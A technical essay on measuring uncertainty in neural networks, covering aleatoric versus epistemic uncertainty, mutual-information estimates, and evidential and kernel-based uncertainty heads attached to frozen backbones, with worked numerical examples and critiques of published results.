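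Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a total overhead of about 1% of the main model's compute, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The illustrative figures from 2025 give a similar total. A probe that uses 0.1% of the main model's compute, plus a classifier that uses 25% but runs on only 5.5% of traffic, comes to 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5%. The separate classifier accounts for more than nine tenths of that, so reducing the probe's compute would save almost nothing, while a more accurate probe that passed on less traffic would reduce the total substantially.

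## What the backbone's own uncertainty can mean

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin, which may be weighted. The best forecast for the next toss of either coin is 50% heads. More tosses would barely change the forecast for the first coin, because its standard error is only half a percentage point. For the second coin, a hundred tosses could move the forecast to 90%.

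Uncertainty about the first coin is almost entirely aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcome, while uncertainty about the second is at least partly epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to this distinction in machine learning. A head that outputs only "50%" doesn't distinguish the two coins.

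This problem is harder for neural networks. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out that a coin can be flipped many times, whereas a network's training data usually contain each input at most once. Learning probabilities therefore requires the assumption that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty depends on such assumptions, so the data contain no true value against which to check an estimate of it.

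The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on what the network receives as input. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two classes overlap when described by one feature. Adding a second feature separates them, which lowers aleatoric uncertainty. But it also leaves more regions without examples, which raises epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the division a modelling convention.

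### Five things a head might report

A head's uncertainty score could track any of five quantities:

- Output spread: how evenly the backbone divides its probability among the possible answers.
- Disagreement: how much predictions would vary among the networks that training could have produced, for example with other random seeds or another sample of data.
- Lack of data: how few training examples resemble the input.
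- Chance of error: how likely the backbone's answer is to be wrong.
- Internal state: a pattern in this backbone's activations that reflects what this particular network has learned, and that nobody could infer from the question alone (privileged knowledge).

Researchers have used several of these as definitions of epistemic uncertainty. The ICLR blog post *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* includes disagreement and lack of data among these definitions, and shows that the definitions can contradict each other. The table gives cases in which the first four quantities differ.

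| Case | Output spread | Disagreement | Similar training data | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tossed 10,000 times | High | Low | Plenty | 50% |
| Confident error on an unfamiliar input | Low | High or low | Little | High |
| Misconception common in the training data | Low | Low | Plenty | High |
| Unfamiliar but easy input | Low | Low | Little | Low |

A network can make confident errors on unfamiliar inputs because its last layer usually computes logits as a linear head does. In the first section's example, φ = (2, −1) gave a logit of 0.8 and a probability of 69%. An unfamiliar input with φ = (20, −10) would give a logit of 10.7 and a probability of 99.998%, even though no training example resembled it. The backbone may also map an unfamiliar input to the same activations as a familiar one, which is called feature collapse. No head using those activations can then distinguish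 the two inputs.

The third case is the hardest to detect. Two language models trained on similar text may both repeat the same popular mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, demonstrate a shared error with networks fitted to a curve. In one region the curve oscillated rapidly and the data had almost no noise. The networks all missed the oscillations in the same way, so they disagreed little. They had also learned to estimate the noise, and their estimates rose to account for the errors, which made the errors look like randomness in the data.

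### Measuring disagreement in bits

The usual measure of disagreement is mutual information. For M networks, where network m assigns probabilities p_m to the possible answers, it is

I = H((1/M) Σₘ pₘ) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, or total uncertainty. The second is the average entropy of the separate predictions, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between them estimates epistemic uncertainty. The table shows the calculation in bits for two networks and two possible answers.

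| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same average prediction, so an observer who sees only the average can't distinguish them. In the last row, if the second answer is correct, both networks are wrong with 90% confidence and the epistemic estimate is still 0. The maximum epistemic estimate is higher with more possible answers. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) explains that disagreement is greatest when each network is certain of a different answer, which gives 2 bits for four networks and four answers.

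For the coin tossed 10,000 times, the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of about 0.00007 bits. For the coin never tossed, if every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, it gives a total of 1 bit, with 0.72 aleatoric and only 0.28 epistemic. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) argues that epistemic uncertainty should be at its maximum here, because we know nothing about the coin. If we learned that it had either two heads or two tails, we would know much more, but the epistemic estimate would rise to 1 bit. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

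The formula does correctly give a narrower quantity, which is how much learning the coin's bias would reduce our uncertainty about the next toss. For the untossed coin this is 0.28 bits, because most possible biases still leave the toss hard to predict. But the value is only as reliable as the set of hypotheses used to compute it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) therefore treats mutual information as an estimate, sometimes a poor one, of how much a model's uncertainty would fall with more data.

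### Networks that agree about something none of them knows

Training can remove disagreement without adding knowledge. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the observations are at input 0, where the label is a fair coin toss. At input 1, the label is "yes" with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on a hidden coin toss. No number of observations at input 0 gives any information about the hidden toss.

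An ensemble that represented this ignorance faithfully would have half its networks predict 0.9 at input 1 and half predict 0.1, giving 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty (first row of the table above). But cross-entropy loss trains each network to predict the average, 0.5 (second row). When Young trained ensembles of eight small networks, their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.53 bits. Calibration checks can't detect the problem, because "yes" is correct half the time across many such problems.

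This example also challenges the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Observations at input 1 would soon reveal the hidden toss, but more observations at input 0 never would. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce.

Disagreement can also be too high. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, x₂ is always 0 in training. The weight w₂ keeps its random initial value, which is also the model's prediction on the new input (0, 1). Doubling the scale of the initial weights therefore doubles the spread of the ensemble's predictions on that input, even though the data are the same. Young proves the general result for linear models with more weights than training examples. An ensemble's disagreement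 thus depends partly on its training settings.

### Whether a single fixed network has epistemic uncertainty

A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input. Gillis and Trappenberg note that it has no ensemble members to compare and no distribution over weights to sample from. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (2026) adds that the network's predictions don't by themselves show how much data or training they are based on. One could conclude that a single network has no epistemic uncertainty.

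A fixed result can still be uncertain relative to the process that produced it. If 52% of 1,000 people in an opinion poll support a policy, that figure is fixed, but it has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points because another sample would probably have given a different figure. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues apply the same idea to networks in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). Their reference for epistemic uncertainty is the spread of predictions for one input across networks trained on fresh datasets of the same size. They measured this spread in a simulation by training a network on each of 100 datasets, then used it to test networks that output a distribution over probabilities, such as a Dirichlet distribution.

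The spread depends on the network type, loss and optimiser as well as the data, so it is a property of a training procedure rather than of one set of weights. It also concerns predictions rather than weights. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's weights but none of its outputs. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) studies the uncertainty about weights that such symmetries leave, which can persist even with more data.

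This reply makes the concept coherent, but a head may still be unable to measure it. Suppose a network's only weight is its estimate of a coin's chance of heads, and that estimate is 0.5. The standard error is 16 percentage points if the estimate came from 10 tosses and half a point if it came from 10,000, but the network is identical in both cases, so no head could recover the difference. A large backbone may retain traces of how familiar an input is, and a head could learn to use them, but only experiments can show whether a particular backbone retains them.

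Retraining a large language model 100 times is far too expensive, so researchers rarely have direct measurements of how much the retrained copies disagree to use as labels. Recording whether the model's answers were right is much easier, but a head trained on those labels estimates the chance of error rather than the disagreement between copies.

### The head's own uncertainty

A head trained on few labels has epistemic uncertainty of its own. Suppose a correctness head, one trained to predict whether the backbone's answer is right, outputs 50%. Its training data may have included thousands of similar questions, half of which the backbone answered correctly, or it may have included none. The two cases differ in the same way as the two coins, except that the missing knowledge is about the backbone's accuracy.

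Retraining the head while keeping the backbone fixed measures this uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025) did this in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, using only 900 training images, a frozen ResNet-50 and a small multilayer head that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. They randomly reweighted the training examples 25 times and trained 25 heads with different seeds on each version. This let them separate disagreement due to the data from disagreement due to the seed.

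For the heads on the frozen backbone, the data component of the uncertainty was about 66% as large as the seed component. For an image network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, it was 11% as large. Changing only the seed therefore missed part of the uncertainty in both experiments, and a larger share of it for the heads on the frozen backbone. The experiments differ in dataset size, in whether the backbone was frozen, and in other ways, so they don't show which difference was responsible.

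Training linear heads from different seeds can miss nearly all of the uncertainty that comes from having limited labels. With cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights, the training problem has a single solution, which every fully trained head reaches whatever its seed. Ten such heads would agree perfectly even if they were trained on only 20 labels. Retraining the head on resampled labeled examples would show how much the solution depends on the particular examples used.

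More labels reduce the head's uncertainty but not the backbone's. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into four parts: variation from training, variation from the choice of data, bias in the model, and a mismatch between training and test data. Each can affect the head and the backbone separately. Unlimited labels and perfect training would remove the first two from the head, but the backbone would still be one of many that pre-training could have produced. Every head attached to it would be affected by its errors, so agreement among those heads is weak evidence that another backbone would give the same answer.

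### Why abstention tests can't tell the kinds apart

Researchers often test a confidence score by letting a system decline the questions with the lowest confidence and measuring its accuracy on the rest. A score does well if it is low for wrong answers, regardless of why they are wrong.

Suppose a backbone answers a 100-question test with 80% accuracy. It gets all 60 familiar, predictable questions right, half of 20 questions about random outcomes it has learned well, and half of 20 questions on unfamiliar subjects. A purely aleatoric score is low only for the random outcomes, and a purely epistemic score is low only for the unfamiliar subjects. With either score, declining the 20 lowest-scoring questions leaves 70 correct answers out of 80, so the test gives the same accuracy, 87.5%, for both.

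Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice because they tend to rise and fall together. According to the ICLR Blogposts review, Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that split uncertainty with the mutual-information formula, and the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999 for every method. The two estimates were also about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution inputs and at predicting noise in human labels.

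This confusion may do no harm if the only goal is to decide when to abstain, since declining a question is reasonable in either case. It matters when deciding how to improve the system. More training examples could help with the unfamiliar subjects, but not with the random outcomes, which would need more informative inputs.

A more informative test changes one source of uncertainty while holding the others fixed. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available data. The randomness in the labels was the same at every size, so a good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should not have fallen as the training set grew. It fell in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, which means the formula had counted some of the missing knowledge as randomness.

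## Heads trained to report how much evidence supports a prediction

A coin that has never been tossed and a coin tossed 10,000 times both have a 50% forecast, so the probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Some researchers therefore train heads to output the amount of evidence as a second number. This number is expressed as a count, but the training labels contain no counts. Under the usual loss, a head scores better the more evidence it reports, even on inputs unlike any in the training data.

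### Evidence as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution

The Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. For C classes it has C positive parameters, α₁ to α_C, which add up to α₀. The density at the probabilities π₁, …, π_C is proportional to

π₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × π_C^(α_C − 1)

The mean probability of class c is m = α_c/α₀, and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α₀ + 1). A larger total α₀ therefore narrows the distribution around the same mean.

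For a coin, we start from α = (1, 1), which makes every probability of heads equally plausible, and add 1 to the matching parameter after each toss. The evidence e is the number of tosses, so α₀ = C + e. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is C/(C + e), which is 1 without evidence and approaches 0 as evidence grows.

| Coin | α | Mean | Standard deviation | C/(C + e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
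| Never tossed | (1, 1) | 50% | 29 points | 1 |
| 5 heads in 10 tosses | (6, 6) | 50% | 14 points | 0.17 |
| 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses | (5,001, 5,001) | 50% | 0.5 points | 0.0002 |

In 2018 Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir proposed evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities for each input. The network learns to produce these parameters like any other output, without counting examples, so their size depends on the training loss.

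### The Evidential Probing Network

Evidential networks normally have to be trained from scratch. In *Evidential Uncertainty Probes for Graph Neural Networks*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead attach a head to a frozen backbone. Their backbones classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using each node's features and links.

The head, called the Evidential Probing Network, is a multilayer perceptron with two layers. It reads φ(x) and outputs one number, the total evidence e. The backbone supplies the class probabilities p, and the two combine as

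α = (C + e)p

Suppose there are three classes, p = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and e = 97. Then α = (80, 10, 10), and the epistemic uncertainty is 3/100, or 0.03. If the head had output e = 0, α would be (2.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the uncertainty would be 1. The mean of the distribution is p in both cases, so the head changes the stated evidence but not the predicted class.

### Why more evidence always lowers the loss

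The basic training loss is the average cross-entropy over probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. If y is the correct class, this equals

ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function close to the logarithm. For whole numbers the difference is a sum of fractions. For example, ψ(20) − ψ(10) = 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19 = 0.719.

The table shows the loss for two inputs in a two-class problem. For the first, the backbone gives each class a probability of 50%. For the second, it gives the correct class a probability of 10%, so it predicts the wrong class.

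| Total α₀ | Reported uncertainty | Loss, correct class at 50% | Loss, correct class at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.719 | 2.55 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 0.696 | 2.33 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0.693 | 2.30 |

Both columns decrease from top to bottom, toward limits of 0.693 and 2.30. These limits are the ordinary cross-entropy of the backbone's own probabilities, which the head can't change. The head can only remove the extra loss from spreading the distribution out, which it does by reporting more evidence. At a total of 20, unlimited further evidence would reduce the loss by another 0.026 on the first input and 0.245 on the second, so the pressure to report more evidence is more than nine times as strong on the input that the backbone gets wrong.

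Yu and colleagues' Theorem 2 describes a head that takes this to its conclusion. They consider a two-class head of the form

e = ReLU(w · exp(Wφ(x) + b) + c)

where ReLU replaces negative values with 0. They set W = 0, w = (1, 1), b = (n, −n) and c = 0. The head then ignores its input and outputs eⁿ + e⁻ⁿ for everything, where e here is the base of natural logarithms. With n = 5 this is about 148. As n grows, the loss approaches the lowest value that any head could reach, but all inputs get the same uncertainty. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input never scores higher than a familiar one, and since every comparison is a tie, the AUROC is 0.5.

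The theorem shows that a useless head can reach the minimum loss, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Yu and colleagues stop training when the loss on validation data no longer improves, and at that point the evidence is finite and can still vary with the input. On OGBN-Arxiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, the head trained with only the basic loss detected unfamiliar classes with an AUROC of about 0.67, which is better than guessing (0.5), even though the loss does not reward detecting them.

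### Two penalties that follow the backbone's confidence

Yu and colleagues add two penalties to stop the evidence from growing everywhere. Both apply to all nodes of the graph, including unlabeled ones.

The first penalty applies to the head's last hidden layer, which has one number per class. It is the squared distance between q, the vector of these numbers, and (C + e)p. It pushes the head to keep the classes apart in that layer, so the head can no longer ignore its input. By Theorem 3, a head trained on this penalty alone can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs almost perfectly, provided the classes are far enough apart.

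That guarantee depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. The proof assumes two familiar classes whose representations form clouds around μ and −μ, and places the unfamiliar inputs in a cloud halfway between them. A classifier is naturally unsure there. In the solution that the proof gives, if the backbone assigns probability p to one of the classes, the evidence works out as

e = p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p

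and the reported uncertainty is 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.9, these are 9.1 and 0.18. The head's score is then a function of the backbone's confidence and contains no further information. An unfamiliar input beyond one of the clouds, where the backbone is 99.998% confident, would get an uncertainty below 0.0001.

The second penalty uses the backbone's confidence openly. Let r be the backbone's highest class probability. With the settings in the paper, the penalty for evidence between 0 and 100 is

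(100 − e)² + ((1 − r)/r) e²

The first term pulls the evidence up towards 100, and the second pulls it down towards 0, more strongly when r is low. Setting the derivative to zero gives e = 100r, so a backbone confidence of 0.8 gives a target of 80. The experimenters chose the constant 100, and it does not depend on how many nodes the backbone was trained on.

A head trained with both penalties may not reproduce the backbone's confidence exactly, because it has limited capacity, takes the representation rather than the probabilities as input, and also has to reduce the basic loss. But its training contains no independent signal of which inputs are unfamiliar, so any advantage over the backbone's confidence has to come from how the head generalises.

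### Results on eight graphs

Yu and colleagues compared 14 methods on eight graphs of citations, co-authors and products bought together. Most graphs had only 20 labelled training nodes per class. For the OOD test, they left some classes out of training and checked whether nodes from those classes received higher epistemic uncertainty. They repeated this with up to five choices of left-out classes. They also tested whether a score could detect misclassified nodes.

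The table gives the average rank of six of the methods, where 1 is best and 14 is worst.

| Method | Detecting unfamiliar classes | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Head with both penalties | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Evidential network trained from scratch, with uncertainty averaged over neighbouring nodes | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Head without penalties | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| Evidential network trained from scratch | 9.5 | 4.3 |
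| Highest probability from an ordinary network | 9.7 | 5.4 |

The penalties improved OOD detection on most graphs. On OGBN-Arxiv, the first raised the AUROC from about 0.67 to 0.77 and the second raised it to 0.84. On PubMed, a citation graph of medical papers, the average rank was 8.8 with or without the penalties, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across all datasets. For the evidential network trained from scratch, averaging uncertainty over neighbouring nodes was enough to improve the rank from 9.5 to 4.9. The ensemble is a weak comparison because its score was the highest probability in the average prediction, which doesn't measure how much the ten networks disagreed.

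The head without penalties ranked best at detecting errors, but this does little to show that it estimates evidence well. The score in this test is the highest value of α_c/α₀. Since α = (C + e)p, the evidence cancels out and leaves the backbone's highest probability, which is also the score in the table's last row. The two rows must therefore differ in rank for another reason, possibly the averaging of Dirichlet parameters over neighbouring nodes, which can change the predictions. On CoraML, a citation graph of machine-learning papers, accuracy was 83.2% with the head and 80.0% for the ordinary network, so the two rows do not score the same set of answers. Yu and colleagues note that the differences in error detection are small.

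The way they set the weights of the two penalties favours their method. For OOD detection, they chose the weights that gave the best AUROC on one set of left-out classes, then used the same weights for the other sets. This tuning required unfamiliar examples, although the training loss does not. The reported average includes the set used for tuning, and the step-by-step test of the penalties used only that set. The other methods kept the settings recommended in their own papers.

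On OGBN-Arxiv, the head took less than a fifth as long to train as the fastest method without a frozen backbone, and about 1/135 as long as the ensemble. The head's time excludes training the backbone. An ordinary network took about 15 times as long to train as the head, so using the head saves this much time only for someone who already has a trained backbone.

When Yu and colleagues switched the backbone to a graph network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, AUROC rose on six of seven graphs. On a graph of photography products, it rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

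### The general argument against learning evidence from labels

The failure of the basic loss is a case of a wider problem. In 2022, Bengs and colleagues argued that minimising a loss on labelled examples does not reward a learner for reporting its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Their argument, in terms of a coin, has four premises:

1. A faithful report depends on how much the learner has observed. The reported uncertainty should shrink as tosses accumulate and vanish in the limit.
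2. The data contain only outcomes. A toss comes up heads or tails. It never reveals the coin's chance of heads, and it contains no label for how unsure a learner should be about that chance.
3. The loss therefore has to compare a reported distribution with single outcomes. The usual method is to average an ordinary loss over probabilities drawn from the distribution.
4. Ordinary losses such as cross-entropy and squared error are convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a distribution is at least as high as the loss at its mean.

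A learner can therefore always replace its distribution with a single value at the mean without increasing the loss. If it gives equal weight to a 90% and a 10% chance of heads, its average cross-entropy on a toss is 1.20, compared with 0.69 if it reports exactly 50%. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the loss is lowest when the learner is completely certain that the chance is 70%, and the same is true after 7,000 heads in 10,000.

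In the Evidential Probing Network, for example, the backbone fixes the mean and the head controls only the spread. One reply to the argument rejects premise 3 by changing the loss, another rejects premise 2 by supplying the missing labels, and a third rejects premise 1 by no longer requiring the reported amounts of evidence to be faithful.

### Adding a penalty for certainty

Most evidential methods add a penalty for departing from a flat distribution over the probabilities. This prevents the collapse to a single value, but the weight of the penalty then determines how much uncertainty the network reports. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the result exactly for a broad family of these methods. If η_c is the true probability of class c for an input and λ is the weight of the penalty, the loss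 is lowest when

α_c = 1 + η_c/λ

The total is C + 1/λ, which does not depend on the number of training examples. For a fair coin and λ = 0.01, the best output is α = (51, 51), and the reported uncertainty is 2/102, or about 0.02. For λ = 0.1, the best output is α = (6, 6), and the reported uncertainty is 2/12, or about 0.17.

Shen and colleagues confirmed this by training evidential networks on image datasets of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, but the average epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The networks' estimates of aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although the randomness in the labels did not.

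Jürgens and colleagues say the penalty sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. In their simulation, networks trained without a penalty reported almost no uncertainty, and their parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty widened the reported range, but it didn't match the spread of predictions across retrained networks at any of the six penalty weights they tried. The mismatch was especially large in the region without training data, where an estimate of missing knowledge matters most.

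The paper also examines a loss that averages the probabilities first and then computes the cross-entropy. It does not reward certainty, but it depends only on the mean, so it has the same value for α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50). Across 40 networks trained on the same data from different random starts, the predicted α varied widely.

A penalty can give the right answer for a coin if it applies once to the whole dataset. With λ = 1, the best distribution after 7 heads and 3 tails is α = (8, 4), which is the correct count. The penalty matters less as tosses accumulate. Evidential methods apply the penalty to every training example, so its influence doesn't fade with more data. The coin's solution is hard to use with a network, because the network outputs a separate distribution for each input, and each input usually comes with only one label. Bengs and colleagues consider reducing λ as the dataset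 grows, but the experimenter would then be setting the uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues found that two proofs in the 2022 paper give a distribution concentrated on a single value an entropy of 0, when it should be minus infinity. With this error corrected, the theorem about small penalties no longer holds. The paper's overall conclusion remains true in a stronger form, because the exact formula shows that for any fixed positive λ, the uncertainty does not vanish even with unlimited data.

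The 2022 simulation is also weaker support than it appears. Its spread is the same for 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 as for 10,000 tosses with λ = 10, and with λ fixed, the spread falls as tosses accumulate. This would happen if the penalty applied once to the whole dataset, so the simulation probably did not test the loss that the paper criticises.

### Whether any other loss could work

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extended the question to all losses that compare a reported distribution with an observed outcome. For ordinary probabilities, strictly proper losses reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. Under cross-entropy, for example, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% gets the lowest expected loss only by reporting 70%. Bengs and colleagues looked for a loss that would do the same for a belief about probabilities and concluded that there seems to be no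 meaningful one for classification or regression.

A short calculation from their definition shows the obstacle. Suppose a learner's belief about a coin has mean m. The expected loss of reporting any distribution R is

m × L(R, heads) + (1 − m) × L(R, tails)

The expected loss depends on the belief only through its mean, m. Since m is 0.5 for both the untossed coin and the coin tossed 10,000 times, any given report has the same expected loss for both coins. No loss of this kind can therefore make a flat distribution the only best report for the first coin and a narrow one the only best report for the second.

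The calculation relies on scoring one outcome at a time. Two tosses of the same coin would provide more information, because the chance of two heads in a row is 1/3 if every bias is equally plausible but 1/4 if the coin is known to be fair. A dataset with several independent labels for each input could therefore reward a faithful report, which an ordinary dataset can't do.

### Learning the spread from an ensemble

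Shen and colleagues point out that the 2023 result does not cover distillation, in which an experimenter trains many networks and then trains a single network to reproduce the distribution of their predictions. The single network's target is a set of probability vectors, which provides the labels missing under premise 2. Shen and colleagues train each of the many networks on a different random subset of the data.

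They compared this method with eight others on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Distillation methods did best at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying wrong answers, with a clearer lead on CIFAR-100. The uncertainty their own method reported also fell as the training set grew. However, distillation requires training all the networks first, which evidential methods were meant to avoid.

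When the frozen backbone is large, retraining only the heads and distilling their predictions would keep the compute manageable, but it would capture the head's uncertainty and not the backbone's.

### What the evidence score can still be used for

Evidential scores may still be useful despite these arguments. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires only a ranking. If a head reports a total of 100 for most familiar inputs and 5 for most unfamiliar ones, a threshold of 50 separates them well, even though the 100 doesn't correspond to 100 actual observations. Theorems about the lowest possible loss also describe a fully trained head with unlimited capacity, whereas real training stops earlier.

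Shen and colleagues explain the good rankings by comparing evidential networks with an older detector, which sums the exponentials of a classifier's logits and flags inputs with a low sum. The total α₀ plays the same role as that sum. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, OOD detection was best at the smallest λ they tried, even though a smaller λ pushes the reported uncertainty on familiar inputs closer to zero at any sample size. A score can therefore get better at detecting OOD inputs while becoming a worse measure of missing knowledge.

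The defence applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input on which someone has tested the ranking, because training on familiar examples doesn't directly constrain the head's output on other inputs. For example, the rankings for the Evidential Probing Network come from classes held out from the same graph, so they are weak evidence about nodes from a different graph. The defence also doesn't support claims that depend on the size of the head's output, such as "this prediction rests on 97 examples" or "more data would halve this uncertainty".

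### Other heads and what each one learns

The Evidential Probing Network learns a single number per input. Other heads for frozen backbones learn several, or learn something other than evidence.

*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (2022) trains the head to output all C parameters. Small layers process features from several depths of the backbone, and a final layer combines their outputs to produce the logarithm of each α_c. The head can therefore give different class probabilities from the backbone as well as report evidence. All six authors also co-wrote the 2024 critique, which lists the method with those trained on a penalised loss of the kind described above.

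*Weight Entropy-Maximised Evidential Metamodel for Uncertainty Quantification* (Bala, Chauhan and Sethi, 2026) builds on this design. Its head has about 0.8 million parameters. The paper adds a term to the loss that stops the head from relying on a single layer of the backbone, and trains the head on noisy copies of familiar images as examples of when to be uncertain. These copies provide a training signal that the basic loss lacks, but the head learns from them to recognise noise, and images can be unfamiliar in other ways.

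In one test, Bala and colleagues used a backbone trained to classify microscope images of breast tissue and took unfamiliar images from three other datasets. The result depended heavily on how they turned the Dirichlet parameters into a score. On BreakHIS, another set of breast-tissue images, AUROC was 0.67 with mutual information and 0.98 with differential entropy, which measures the spread of the distribution. But on skin lesions, it was 0.95 with mutual information and 0.88 with differential entropy. Someone who doesn't know which unfamiliar images to expect therefore can't choose the better score in advance. Bala and colleagues did not compare the head with an ensemble or measure its calibration.

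*Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) trains a small module to rescale and shift the backbone's logits for each input, and uses the results as Dirichlet parameters. This can change the evidence without changing the prediction. For example, if α is the exponential of the logits, logits of (2, 0) give α = (7.4, 1). Adding 2.3 to both logits multiplies the parameters by about ten but leaves the class probabilities at 88% and 12%. The paper reports better uncertainty estimates than other add-on methods for image classifiers and for language models answering questions, with no loss of accuracy. These results support the method as a practical uncertainty score, but they don't show that its evidence totals track the amount of relevant training data.

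BayesCap (Upadhyay et al., 2022) learns to predict the likely size of the backbone's errors. It takes the output of a frozen image-to-image network, such as an enlarged photograph, and learns to reproduce it along with an error distribution for each pixel, using the correct images as labels. A wide distribution means that errors were large for similar outputs in training, which could be due to randomness or to missing knowledge.

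*CUPID* (2026) attaches a module to one intermediate layer of the frozen backbone and estimates the two kinds of uncertainty in separate branches. One branch learns to predict the noise in the data. The other learns to reconstruct the layer's activations, and the rest of the backbone then runs on the reconstruction. The resulting change in the backbone's output is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

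The score counts reconstruction errors only where they affect the prediction. Suppose an activation is 5, its reconstruction is 4, and the rest of the backbone multiplies by 3. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction changes the output from 15 to 12, so the score is based on a difference of 3. If the rest of the backbone did not use that activation, the same error would have no effect.

The reconstruction branch avoids the problem with learning evidence from class labels because its target, the activations themselves, is observable. But it relies on unfamiliar activations being harder to reconstruct, and a flexible branch may reconstruct them well anyway. Feature collapse is a more serious problem because *CUPID*, like any head that receives only the collapsed activations, can't detect it.

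## Heads that measure distance from the training data or disagreement

An evidential head has to learn how much evidence to report, but its loss doesn't reward it for reporting the right amount. Other heads calculate an uncertainty score instead of learning it. Some measure how far an input's representation is from those of the training examples. Others are used in groups, and the score is how much their predictions differ. All of these heads can use only the information that the backbone's activations preserve.

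### The kernel-variance head

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) points out that a classifier's confidence depends on how far a representation is from the boundary between classes. Confidence can therefore be very high for an unfamiliar input. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process depends instead on distance from the data. A Gaussian process treats an unknown function as random and assumes that the function has similar values at nearby inputs, so observing it at one point reduces the variance there and nearby but hardly changes it far away.

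To use this as a head, we store the representations of some training examples, called the support, and define the similarity of two representations as

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ is the bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades. The uncertainty of a new representation z is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here Z is the support, k(z, Z) lists the similarity of z to each stored representation, K holds the similarities among those representations, and λ allows for noise in the observations. The formula contains no labels because the variance of a Gaussian process depends on the inputs observed, not on the values observed there.

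With one stored representation and λ = 0.01, the formula becomes u = 1 − k²/1.01.

| Distance from the stored representation | Similarity k | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 bandwidth | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 2 bandwidths | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 3 bandwidths | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

If n stored representations are identical, the uncertainty at that point is λ/(n + λ). With λ = 1, it is 0.5 after one example and 0.0001 after 10,000. The head's uncertainty therefore depends on the number of examples, unlike that of an evidential head trained with a fixed penalty. But the experimenter chooses λ, which determines how much each example reduces the uncertainty. With λ = 0.01, a single example reduces it to about 0.01.

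### A test on a robot policy

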